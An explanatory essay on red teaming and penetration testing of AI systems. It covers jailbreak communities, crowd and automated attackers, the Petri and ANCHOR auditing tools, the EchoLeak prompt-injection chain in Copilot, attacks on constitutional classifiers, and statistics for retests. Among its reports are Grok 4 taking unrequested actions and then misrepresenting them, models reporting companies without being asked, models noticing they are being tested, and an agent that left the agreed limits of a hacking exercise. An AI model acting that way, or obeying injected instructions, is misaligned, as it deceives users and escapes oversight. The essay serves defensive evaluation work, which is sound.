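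These cases date from 2022 to 2024. More recently, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes tests in which one model acts out scenarios with another. Grok 4, a model from xAI, scored unusually high for deceiving users. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that Grok 4 repeatedly did something nobody had requested and then misrepresented it when questioned. They could not have learned this from the score alone. Anthropic competes with xAI, though it has published the tool so that others can run similar tests.

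### How testers work

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, many of them in their spare time. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. The researchers first approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each one for more names. The participants included professors, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most were men. The researchers approached 12 practitioners who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview.

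They used *grounded theory*, a method in which researchers build an explanation from what people tell them instead of testing a hypothesis. They invited participants to demonstrate an attack, recorded 1,603 minutes of video, and attached 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages. By the end, new interviews were adding little to the categories.

Participants had no agreed name for what they did. Six said "prompt engineering", four said "red teaming", and others suggested "alchemy" or "spellcasting". The researchers chose "LLM red teaming" (LLM stands for large language model) and gave it five characteristics:

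- It seeks limits, because people try to get a model to do what its makers did not want.
- The people doing it mean no harm.
- They work by hand.
- It is a team effort, even among strangers, because they borrow and adapt each other's prompts.
- It takes an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together without knowing why they work.

Some of these characteristics follow from the choice of participants. People who share their attacks openly are likely to be cooperative and well-meaning, and the researchers had decided to study manual work, so the study doesn't show that red teaming has to be manual. The alchemist mindset is more informative, and it fits poorly with the orderly records that OpenAI asks for. Most participants had no system for recording prompts or outputs, though many thought they should have one. Developers also kept changing the models, so an attack that worked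 one day could fail the next, and someone who had saved only a screenshot might soon be unable to show that the model's failure had happened.

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe each attack by the system attacked, the person the testers imitate, the methods used, the weakness exploited and the resulting harm. They recommend choosing a possible harm first and working backwards from it, because the same model poses much more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

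The team does not always imitate attackers. In one exercise, it played users in distress, such as someone grieving or thinking about self-harm, to see how a chatbot would respond. The team has also found that simple attacks written by hand often work as well as methods that calculate an optimal input from a model's inner workings, and sometimes better. With one model that accepted both pictures and text, the testers had far more success using pictures, which had not received enough attention in the model's safety training.

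One of Microsoft's eight lessons is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that benchmarks measure harms somebody has already defined, so they are unreliable when a model gains a new ability. For example, as models became more persuasive, the team connected one to speech software and built a working demonstration of an automated phone scam. They also argue that no single set of benchmarks can fully assess safety, because the danger depends on where people use the system.

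Red teaming and fixed-set evaluations have different purposes, but in practice they overlap, even at Microsoft. To look for gender bias, Microsoft's red team asked an image generator for people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without specifying their gender, ran each prompt 50 times, and labelled the results by hand. This was close to a small fixed-set evaluation, because the team wrote the prompts in advance and counted the results at the end. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that the methods complement each other.

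### From crowds to programs

In 2022, two research groups searched for failures on a much larger scale, one using paid crowdworkers and the other using a language model.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks on chatbots of three sizes and four types. At each turn, the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. This doubled the chances of catching a bad answer and produced data for training another model to score harmfulness. The paper reports that chatbots trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they got bigger, while the other types did not.

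One of those other types had no special safety training, only a set of example conversations showing good behaviour. This had seemed to protect chatbots in the group's earlier static tests, but against people who could adapt, these chatbots were not significantly harder to attack than plain ones. The number of workers in the study is also misleading, because about 50 of them made roughly 80 percent of the attacks, or some 600 each.

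In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a model write the attacks. They prompted it for questions to ask someone, sent the questions to a DeepMind chatbot, and used a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to pick out offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies (3.7 percent).

At first, the program didn't adapt to its results. The researchers then fed those results back to it. In one version, they showed the question-writing model examples that had tended to work and asked for more. In another, they trained it by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as the reward. Automated red teaming now often has this structure, in which an attacker proposes an input, a grader scores the response, and the score guides the next proposal.

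After reinforcement learning, the attacker model drew offensive replies from the chatbot more than 40 percent of the time, but 78 percent of its questions contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often produced an offensive answer, so training reinforced that question. These results came from the weakest penalty the researchers tried for straying too far from the model's original way of writing. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those written by paid human attackers.

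A high success rate can therefore mean that the program found the same failure thousands of times. When the aim is to discover failures, the number of different ones matters more than the success rate. People and programs also seem to try different kinds of questions. Offensive questions made up 36 percent of those written by people, compared with 2.3 percent of those the model generated without feedback. A program that generates innocuous questions may be better at finding failures that would upset an ordinary user.

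The grader also limits what the method can find. A classifier trained to detect insults will probably pass a polite email that reveals someone's medical history. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier can also miss failures of the kind it was built to find, and they recommend their method as a complement to manual testing.

### A current auditing tool

Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for automated auditing, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher starts by writing a *seed instruction*, a plain description of the situation to test. For the email assistant, it might be "see what happens when two colleagues quarrel and the user asks for a summary".

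An *auditor* model then plans and acts out the situation with the target. It writes the user's messages, invents tools for the target, and makes up the results when the target uses them. It adapts during the conversation and can return to an earlier point to try something else. A *judge* model scores each transcript for traits such as deception, mainly to help the researchers find the most worrying ones to read and decide which seeds to revise. Because people prepare the seeds and scoring categories in advance, Petri combines a fixed list of situations with a live search within each one.

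In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Some of these seeds gave the target a routine office task and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the company's files. Models sometimes tried to report the company without being asked, even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. The researchers then changed one feature of the situation at a time and found that models reported less when their instructions gave them less independence. Anthropic suspects that the models are partly following familiar story patterns. A human team running the same experiment would have had to build all the fictional companies itself.

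By January 2026, the library had grown to 181 seeds. Anthropic ran each one with two different auditors and had three judges score every transcript, which produced 1,086 scores for each target model. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that give a model a chance to misbehave.

In the new version, the researchers also tried to make the tests harder to recognise. A program checked the auditor's messages and sent back implausible ones for rewriting, and the researchers rewrote many seeds by hand. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models said they were being tested, with a median drop of 47.3 percent. Several models also took fewer unrequested actions. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave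 now came later, among more mundane material, and some models missed them. A more realistic test can therefore make a model look better behaved than it is.

The choice of auditor also affects the results. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an automated auditor elicits can depend on the context it is given. *ANCHOR* (2026) presents a tool that audits real coding agents carrying out real actions, whereas Petri simulates those actions. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, ANCHOR got a harm-and-risk score of 82.1 and Petri got 13.0. Petri did no better when ANCHOR's developers gave it their own tasks, role-play instructions and a stronger auditor model. They attribute the remaining gap to ANCHOR's specially trained auditor and its harness. Their comparison needs independent confirmation, but a gap that large suggests that a low score may reflect a weak auditor.

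Another reason for caution has been that Anthropic developed Petri, and the tool's pilot ranked Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the lowest-risk model, slightly ahead of GPT-5. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Version 3.0, released at the same time, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately.

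Automation makes it easier to run many tests. A researcher can test a hunch with minutes of work, then repeat the run to help gauge how often a failure occurs. Automation helps less with coming up with hunches. Anthropic spends most of its seed-writing time brainstorming behaviours and scenarios, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. The auditor can turn up unexpected behaviour within a scenario, as in the sugar case, but people still choose most of what to investigate.

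Microsoft divides the work similarly. Its free toolkit, PyRIT, can generate attacks, run them and score the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models are good enough at judging simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. The researchers also want humans to judge how a reply would feel to someone in distress.

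### Is it theatre?

The strongest criticism is that outsiders can learn little from a company's claim to have red-teamed its model. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six exercises, including the crowdworker and DeepMind studies from 2022, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no consensus on what red teaming should cover, who should do it or what to report. They conclude that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a display that reassures people more than it protects them.

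In two of the six exercises, testing lasted six or seven months before release, while crowd testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Testers in a hurry tended to return to behaviour that was easy to provoke, so harder risks could go untested. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and the full cost was not disclosed for any of them. All six found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model, and developers often gave few details of their fixes.

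Feffer and colleagues also object to the choice of risks. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks that people may disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that Feffer's group considers unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information. That division is debatable, since the group put bomb-making instructions among the risks people may disagree about.

In all six cases, red teaming did reveal harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The developers released their models, which may have been reasonable if they had fixed the problems first, but readers often can't tell whether they did. Feffer and colleagues relied on public accounts, and they acknowledge that companies may do better work in private.

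Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers might disclose who the testers were, which builds they examined and when, what they looked for, and some findings that influenced decisions. OpenAI has published such details for several releases. Feffer and colleagues would also have developers disclose any significant risks that the team knowingly left untested. That seems especially useful, because someone buying an email assistant could then see that the team hadn't tested it for prompt injection.

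Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold some results, since publishing a working attack can help attackers. But this doesn't justify secrecy about the testers' hours, areas of work or costs. The EU AI Act's duty to document adversarial testing partly addresses this secrecy, but documents that stay in a company's files do little for the public.

Better records would also help. Feffer and colleagues want every report to state the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other evaluations the model went through. They also list questions for organisers, including how much risk would be acceptable. A company that answers these before testing starts will find it harder to declare any result a success. Microsoft's way of describing attacks could make reports easier to compare, though Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that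 such frameworks are often too restrictive. Testers also need room to describe unexpected behaviour, such as GPT-4o's imitation of a voice, which a form made for known problems might not have covered.

Others want more of the public to take part. Open events such as the DEF CON contest bring in people a company would not have thought to hire, and prize competitions can attract skilled attackers. But the DEF CON organisers limited each participant to a single task, so the testing was shallow despite the large number of testers. Feffer and colleagues propose giving a crowd open-ended instructions and much more time, with experts to help judge the results. They found no example of this among their six cases.

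Adding more testers would not determine who acts on the findings. Company staff may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, and outsiders who would recommend it usually cannot enforce it. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI say that red teaming also needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way of holding people accountable for the risks it uncovers.

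## How penetration testing works on AI systems

Security specialists had worked out a procedure for penetration testing long before chatbots existed. One standard account is NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008). An older approach, the *flaw hypothesis method*, came from the System Development Corporation, the contractor that hosted the 1965 security conference. Weissman set it out for the US Navy in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems* (1995), about twenty years after he first described it.

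### From an agreement to a retest

A penetration test begins with a written agreement between the testers and the system's owner on which machines the testers may attack and which they must leave alone. NIST recommends naming each excluded system, and gives the example of a payroll database that the organisation can't risk disrupting. If another company runs part of the network, it usually has to consent in writing. This will often apply to AI products, because a firm that sells an email assistant, for example, may rent both the model and the servers from someone else.

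The agreement, or *rules of engagement*, also authorises actions the organisation normally forbids, such as breaking into an account. It sets out what everyone should do if the testers damage something or find a real intruder. Testers log each command with the time, partly so that the owner can tell their attacks from anyone else's. An AI agent may ignore the agreed limits even if the human testers respect them, as GPT-6 Astra did when it left AISI's hacking exercise.

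The two sides must also decide what the imagined attacker knows. NIST describes an outsider, who starts with little more than some network addresses, and an insider, who has an ordinary employee's access. For the email assistant, an outsider can only send the user mail. An insider might be a colleague who shares folders with the user and has seen the assistant's instructions.

The testers then gather information and guess where the flaws are. Weissman's teams studied the design documents, held long sessions in which everyone attacked the design on paper, and wrote each suspected flaw on its own sheet. Weissman lists ten places to look, including flaws in similar systems, assumptions about the state in which a system starts, and the interfaces between components, which often nobody is assigned to design. One system arrived from its manufacturer with the training accounts still on it, so anyone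 who knew the passwords could log in as an administrator.

The team ranks the sheets by how likely each flaw is and how much damage it would do, and usually drops the lowest-ranked ones. For the email assistant, one sheet might read "treats text in an incoming email as if the user had typed it" and another "approves recipients by the name shown, not the address". Both would rank high, and a programmer could confirm or rule out the second flaw in an afternoon by reading the code.

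Weissman wanted evaluators to confirm most flaws by reading code and documents. Each evaluator worked through 10 to 20 sheets a month. Live tests cost more and could crash the machine, so he advised running them on a separate copy. He found them the quickest way to settle flaws that were complicated or depended on timing. NIST puts more weight on live attacks because exploiting a flaw proves that it exists, whereas scanning software may report only a possible flaw.

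Testers can still find flaws in the programs around a model by reading the code, but this works much less well for the model itself, because nobody can inspect a trained network and find its weaknesses the way a programmer finds a missing check. Testers of AI systems therefore rely more on live attacks than Weissman's testers did.

After confirming a flaw, the testers find out what an attacker could do with it. The first successful attack often gives them little, so they use it to look for the next one. Testers look for such combinations in most tests, a practice Weissman calls "beading". Suppose a hidden instruction can make the email assistant add a stranger to the user's contacts, and the check on private files approves anyone in the contacts. Each flaw looks minor alone, but together they give the stranger access to the files.

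The testers then report what they found, how serious it is and how to fix it, though NIST wants them to report the worst flaws immediately. They should also look for the cause. In one study that Weissman cites, testers traced a simple coding error to a piece of code that programmers had reused in several places, so one discovery exposed many flaws. *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025), a set of UC Davis lecture slides, still teaches the flaw hypothesis method. According to the slides, a test's value comes from its documentation and conclusions, including whether flaws are endemic, rather than from whether the testers got in.

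The system's owner normally repairs the flaws. NIST advises that testers can then verify a repair only by running a "mirror copy" of the original test. Weissman goes further and wants the whole evaluation repeated, because the repair may have introduced new flaws.

### Flaws or treasure

Searching for flaws could go on forever, so the plan has to specify when to stop. Weissman lists five stopping points: the testers have found a set number of flaws, worked for a set time, reached a dummy target, broken the security policy badly enough, or run out of money and staff. In his experience, testing usually stopped because money and staff ran out. He thought about four people working for no more than six months was best, since the work is exhausting and teams become less productive after that.

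Weissman disliked dummy targets because preparing and debugging a break-in wastes time that testers could spend finding more flaws. In the early 1980s, a highly sensitive agency gave a team a week to reach a dummy file on a system that it considered well protected. Within an hour, the team had found the flaws it expected and planted code to get around the access controls. An error of a few bytes in that code made a terminal print uncontrollably in front of the agency's observer, and the testers had to use another terminal to repair the damage. The agency called off the exercise, convinced that it needed a serious examination of its flaws.

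His argument is good if the purpose is to repair the system. A team that gets the dummy files out of the email assistant on the first day and then stops has told the developers about only one route. If the developers instead want to know whether a protection does what they claim, the target is useful because it prevents arguments about what counts as success. Tests of AI safeguards mostly have this second purpose, though tests of the software around a model can have either.

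### Attacking the system around the model

An AI product contains a lot of ordinary software, any part of which can fail even when the model behaves perfectly. The email assistant holds *credentials*, such as the passwords or keys that let it into the user's mailbox. It has permission to use certain tools and is connected to certain data. Another program displays its answers and may load pictures and links. The developers may also isolate some components so that a break-in can't spread.

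Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found a case like this in a service that used generative AI to process video. The service relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common free program for handling video. That version allowed *server-side request forgery*, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests to machines that the outsider can't reach directly. Someone who uploaded a specially made video could have reached internal resources and gained further privileges. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it in an environment without network access. The isolation matters at least as much as the update, because it also limits the damage from future flaws in FFmpeg.

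Testing the model alone would not have found this flaw. It was in the program that handled the file, regardless of what the model did with it, so even many prompts might have produced no suspicious answers. A penetration tester could have found it by checking which components were out of date, without sending the model anything.

The second case involves the model more closely. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Aim named it EchoLeak, and the public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. An attacker only had to send someone an email, and the recipient didn't have to click on anything. When the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email together with private material and follow instructions hidden in the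 email. It could then include some of the private material in its answer, in a form that caused the recipient's own software to send that material to the attacker.

EchoLeak was what Weissman called a string of beads, because it chained together ways past several protections, including a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on outside links and images. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The company said it knew of no customers who had been affected.

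Testing the model alone could have found part of this, because testers can check whether a model obeys instructions buried in a document. But such a test would end when the model had written its answer, and someone reading that answer might have recorded it as only slightly odd. The data left the company only when another program displayed the answer, and the attack could reach that data only because the system had put a stranger's email beside the user's private files.

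### Attacking a safeguard

Testers can also attack a safeguard directly by typing into the product as a user is meant to, without having to break into anything. For this they need a clear claim about what the safeguard should stop.

Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* are filters that check what a user asks and what the model writes, and they are supposed to block help with subjects such as chemical weapons. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, the "constitution" in the name. The filters were meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that work on nearly every forbidden question, and Anthropic did not claim that they would block every forbidden sentence. Someone making a weapon would need answers to many questions, so a trick that works on only one of them is much less useful.

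Anthropic twice invited outsiders to attack its filters, first through a bounty of up to $15,000 on a prototype and then through a public challenge in February 2025.

| | Bounty on the prototype | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| What counted as success | One jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions | Getting through all eight levels, each with a forbidden question; a universal jailbreak earned more |
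| Outcome | Nobody succeeded | Four people got through every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

The bounty and the challenge tested different builds, so their results don't establish that the filters got worse. The prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic made it more permissive before the challenge. The challenge also drew more people, and a single winner could be a matter of luck. The build matters when citing these results, because the bounty's 3,000 hours did not test the later filter.

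Anthropic also ran a fixed-set evaluation of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. Without the filters, 86 percent succeeded, compared with 4.4 percent with an updated version of the filters. These figures are useful for comparing builds, but Anthropic could not have learned from them whether a determined person would find one strategy that worked on everything.

### Hours as a measure of strength

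Measuring a protection by the work needed to defeat it is an old idea. Weissman accepts that a penetration test can't show that a system is flawless, but argues that it can put a reasonable bound on the knowledge and experience an intruder would need. NIST likewise says a test can determine how sophisticated an attacker would likely need to be. The bound was very low for some early systems. Weissman quotes a 1976 study of an IBM operating system in which researchers found more than twenty weaknesses in under 10 hours of work, and then kept finding about one an hour each.

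AISI has also reported its tests of AI safeguards by how long experts take to break them. In December 2025, it compared two models released six months apart. Its experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both, but it took them about 10 minutes for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second, roughly a fortyfold increase.

The number of hours testers take to break a safeguard is easier to use than a verdict of "broken" or "not broken". A developer can compare 7 hours with the time an attacker in the threat model could spend. Seven hours might put off someone who is merely curious, but it would hardly deter a well-funded group. Developers can also use the hours to track whether a safeguard is improving, even if testers always defeat it in the end.

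But the total depends a lot on the tester's experience. An AISI specialist who has broken a dozen earlier models brings years of practice to those 7 hours, while a beginner might never find a jailbreak. The same beginner could copy one that a specialist had published in minutes. A report should therefore make clear whether the testers measured the effort to discover a flaw or the effort to use it.

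A crowd's total hours can also overstate how thoroughly a system was tested. The 3,700 hours in Anthropic's challenge average about 11 per person, and the bounty's total averages about 16. Eleven hours may not be enough to learn how a filter behaves and then invent a new way around it, so 339 people working for 11 hours each are probably a weaker test than a few experts working for months. A few participants probably did much of the work, as in Anthropic's 2022 experiment with crowdworkers, so a breakdown by person would be more informative than the total.

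### A red-teaming manual with a penetration tester's procedure

The procedure has carried over to AI quite well, though often under the name "red teaming". The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* on 20 October 2026. The manual's eight phases closely follow those of a penetration test. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described what testers do in each phase of the draft that OWASP released for comment.

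| Step in a penetration test | Phases in the manual | What testers do with an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Agree scope and rules | Planning | Set objectives, choose the team and write the rules of engagement |
| Gather information and suspect flaws | Reconnaissance; attack surface mapping | Work out which model is in use, then chart its data connections and guardrails |
| Confirm flaws | Exploitation | Try attacks such as prompt injection, tampering with stored documents and copying the model |
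| Show the consequence | Persistence; impact assessment | See whether the attack outlasts one chat session and what data it exposes |
| Report | Reporting | Score the attacks and explain them to managers, engineers and compliance staff |
| Repair and retest | Remediation | Add ways to detect the attack and keep it as a test for later builds |

The persistence phase of penetration testing also applies to AI agents. An intruder on an ordinary network may install something that lets him back in. An attacker who corrupts an AI agent's memory gets much the same benefit, because the agent carries the false information into its next conversation. Testers who open a new chat for every attempt would miss this.

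The name still causes confusion because OWASP intends the manual for safety and robustness as well as security. Testers could follow it for red teaming or for a penetration test, depending on the goal they set in the planning phase. OWASP's other guidance also mixes the terms. *AI security testing* lists a similar series of steps, beginning with objectives and scope, and refers readers to the scoping phase "in AI Red Teaming" to decide which threats matter.

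An attacker can do more with an AI system that has tools than manipulate its outputs or extract training data. The email assistant can send files, and Copilot could read them. SC Media, a trade publication for security staff, argues that AI red teaming can't follow the usual sequence because a model has no equivalent of *shell access*, the ability to type commands into a computer one has broken into, which leaves an attacker only those two options. That may be true of a chatbot with no tools, but SC Media also warns that a compromised tool can make an AI system act against the resources connected to it.

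### Is reproducible testing impossible?

SC Media also makes the common argument that ordinary penetration testing assumes the same input always produces the same output, whereas a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. It concludes that this makes reproducible exploit development "impossible using standard methodology".

A prompt can succeed against an AI model on Monday and fail on Tuesday although nobody has changed anything. Ordinary software can be unpredictable too. NIST's list of flaws that penetration testers commonly exploit includes *race conditions*, where an attack works only if it arrives during a brief moment while a program has extra privileges. Weissman's testers also dealt with flaws that depended on timing. A tester learns very little from one failed attempt at such an attack, so testers were already repeating attacks before language models existed.

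With a model, testers need to reproduce an attack's success rate. If an email attack worked in 12 of 50 tries, or 24 percent, the usual statistical margin puts the true rate between about 14 and 37 percent. A second team running the same attack on the same build would not see it succeed on the same tries, but should get a rate in roughly that range. NeuralTrust mentions two such measures in OWASP's draft, the attack success rate and *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A good measure lets testers compare two builds, but they still have to measure the new one, so NeuralTrust's claim that this scoring lets results "hold up across model updates" is too optimistic.

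The attack's success rate matters most in the retest. Suppose the developers' repair did nothing, and the attack still works 24 percent of the time. If the testers try it once, there is a 76 percent chance that it fails and the repair looks successful. The chance that every try fails is still 25 percent after 5 tries, and falls to about 0.4 percent after 20. A retest therefore has to repeat the original number of attempts, and an attack that rarely worked needs far more attempts than the one in this example.

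Much of an AI system behaves the same way on every run. An outdated video program, for example, mishandles the same file every time. Testers can also leave the model out of a test by assuming that an attacker has already fooled it. To test the check on private files, they can submit the forwarding request directly, as a deceived assistant would, and see whether the check stops it. The result should be the same each time.

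A more serious obstacle is that the target changes. Weissman insisted that developers give testers a frozen copy and not alter it, even if they already knew what to fix. Companies that sell access to a model may change the model, its instructions or its filters at any time, and the hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed lost working attacks that way. Unless testers record the build, the settings, the scoring rule and the number of attempts, nobody can tell whether a different result comes from chance or from an update. NIST also warns about staff who tighten a system's settings before an announced test and loosen them afterwards. A developer could do the same with a filter's sensitivity.

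### Why repairs are harder

SC Media's argument about repairs is stronger. In ordinary software, a programmer can often remove a flaw completely. For example, if the email assistant approves recipients by display name, the programmer can make it check addresses instead, which stops every attack that relied on the name.

A flaw in how a model treats instructions has no single place to repair. An attacker can state the same instruction in many ways, such as politely, urgently, in another language, or spread over three emails. A filter that blocks the tester's exact wording will pass a retest with that wording but may stop nothing else. Weissman's generalisation step, which was mainly a way to find more flaws, therefore becomes essential to the retest. After confirming that one email succeeds, the testers need to work out what made it succeed, write new versions with the same feature, and withhold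 some of them from the developers. If the repair stops only the versions the developers saw, the underlying flaw remains.

Retraining can also fix a flaw only partly, so that the model obeys a hidden instruction less often but may still obey it sometimes. Suppose retraining cuts the email attack's success rate from 24 to 3 percent. If an attacker sends 50 such emails and each has an independent chance of success, the attacker still has a 78 percent chance of getting the files at least once.

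Developers may therefore do better to fix the software around the model. If the assistant has no permission to send private files to an address the user hasn't approved, and the check compares addresses correctly, a hidden instruction can still fool the assistant, but the assistant can't send the files. The drawback is that the user has to approve each new recipient.

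## What a clean result proves in each test

A single test can prove that the email assistant can forward a private file to a stranger, but even if it ignores a thousand hidden instructions, it may still obey the next one. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said in 1970 that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. CSET applies the same rule to red teaming and warns that people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe.

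A failure counts as evidence only if the grader was right, and it shows that something can happen but not how often. A clean result is still useful. Passing a fixed-set evaluation can put an upper limit on a failure rate, a red team's records can give a rough idea of how much is left to find, and an unsuccessful penetration test gives some evidence of how much work a break-in would take.

### Passing a fixed set

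Suppose the developers retrain the email assistant after it fails its refusal test, and the new build refuses 15 of the 1,000 harmless requests. That is 1.5 percent, which is under the limit of 2 percent, but another 1,000 requests of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the *standard error* with every score, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For a pass rate or failure rate p on n independent cases, it is

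√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error here is about 0.38 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, so it runs from about 0.75 to 2.25 percent. The build passed, but its true refusal rate could still be over the limit.

When nothing fails, p is 0 and the formula gives a standard error of 0, which wrongly implies certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this happening on a real benchmark of 20 questions. In simulations where they knew the true score, they also found that the usual intervals were too narrow on small sets. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend other standard methods that still work at 0 and 100 percent.

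If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 cases, this chance falls to 5 percent when p is just under 1 percent, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent if all 300 pass. In general the bound is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication with an operation and might assume they never would.

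| Cases, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million similar uses | Chance that the set would catch a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 | 0.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 100 | 95% |

A set of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses. In a million uses, that failure would occur about 100 times. This could end the product if each failure leaks a folder, but would only be a nuisance if each one is a needlessly refused letter.

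The upper bound means that if the rate were higher than 1 percent, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate is probably close to 1 percent, or that there is a 95 percent chance that it is lower.

All these figures assume that the cases are independent, but test sets often contain families of similar cases. Suppose the 300 cases are 30 emails, each rewritten ten times. If the assistant treats all ten versions of an email alike, the developers effectively have 30 cases, and the bound rises from 1 percent to 9.5 percent. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times as large. Rerunning the same questions averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't solve this problem because it adds no new questions. In one of Miller's examples, unlimited reruns would remove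 only two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error).

The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test cases. If the developers wrote all 300 in English, a clean result gives no bound on the failure rate in Turkish. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions people had asked chatbots. By two measures, the prompts within the sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. This is to be expected, since most people don't ask chatbots for anything harmful. Kaur acknowledges that the sets could still resemble real attacks, but knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

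A clean result means only that the grader detected no failures. If the grader misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate after 300 clean cases is about 2 percent.

### When the model gets more than one chance to fail

An attacker can keep trying, so even a small chance of success per try adds up. If each of k independent tries works with chance p, they all fail with chance (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one works with chance 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1 percent, the chance that at least one works is 63 percent after 100 tries. CAISI saw success rates rise in this way when it repeated attacks on AI agents.

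Testers often know only the average p over many cases, and putting an average into this formula can be very misleading. Suppose they try 100 hidden-instruction emails on two assistants. Every email has a 1 percent chance of working on the first assistant, while on the second, two emails work half the time and the other 98 never work. The average is 1 percent for both.

After 100 tries with each email, about 63 emails will have worked at least once on the first assistant, but only two on the second. The formula predicts 63 for both. However, an attacker who knows which emails work best would much rather attack the second assistant, because five tries with one of the two good emails will succeed at least once 97 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for any email sent to the first. For the second assistant, the average overstates how many of the attacks will ever work and understates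 how well the best ones work.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a similar pattern in two versions of Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta. They took 100 harmful prompts and collected 49 answers to each prompt under each of 49 settings, including different *temperatures*, which control how random the model's answers are. The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed at about 20 percent on average, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful answer in 49 rose with the temperature. Many prompts became less likely to produce a harmful answer, while others that had almost never produced one now had a small chance of doing so, which was often enough to produce at least one in 49 tries.

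An attack can also look much better than another because it had more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method succeeded 89 percent of the time and an established one 31 percent. The new method had 392 tries at each prompt, while the established one was scored on a single answer. A prompt with a 1 percent chance of success per answer will succeed at least once in 392 answers about 98 percent of the time, so the two rates don't show which method is better.

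One study tried the simplest possible attack, sending each harmful prompt unchanged 50 times at a high temperature. This got at least one harmful answer for 83 percent of prompts on a small Llama 2 model. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88 percent on that model with about as many tries. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of a sophisticated jailbreak's apparent success may come from repetition. A clean result from one answer per prompt is very weak evidence of how the model will respond when someone regenerates the answer many times.

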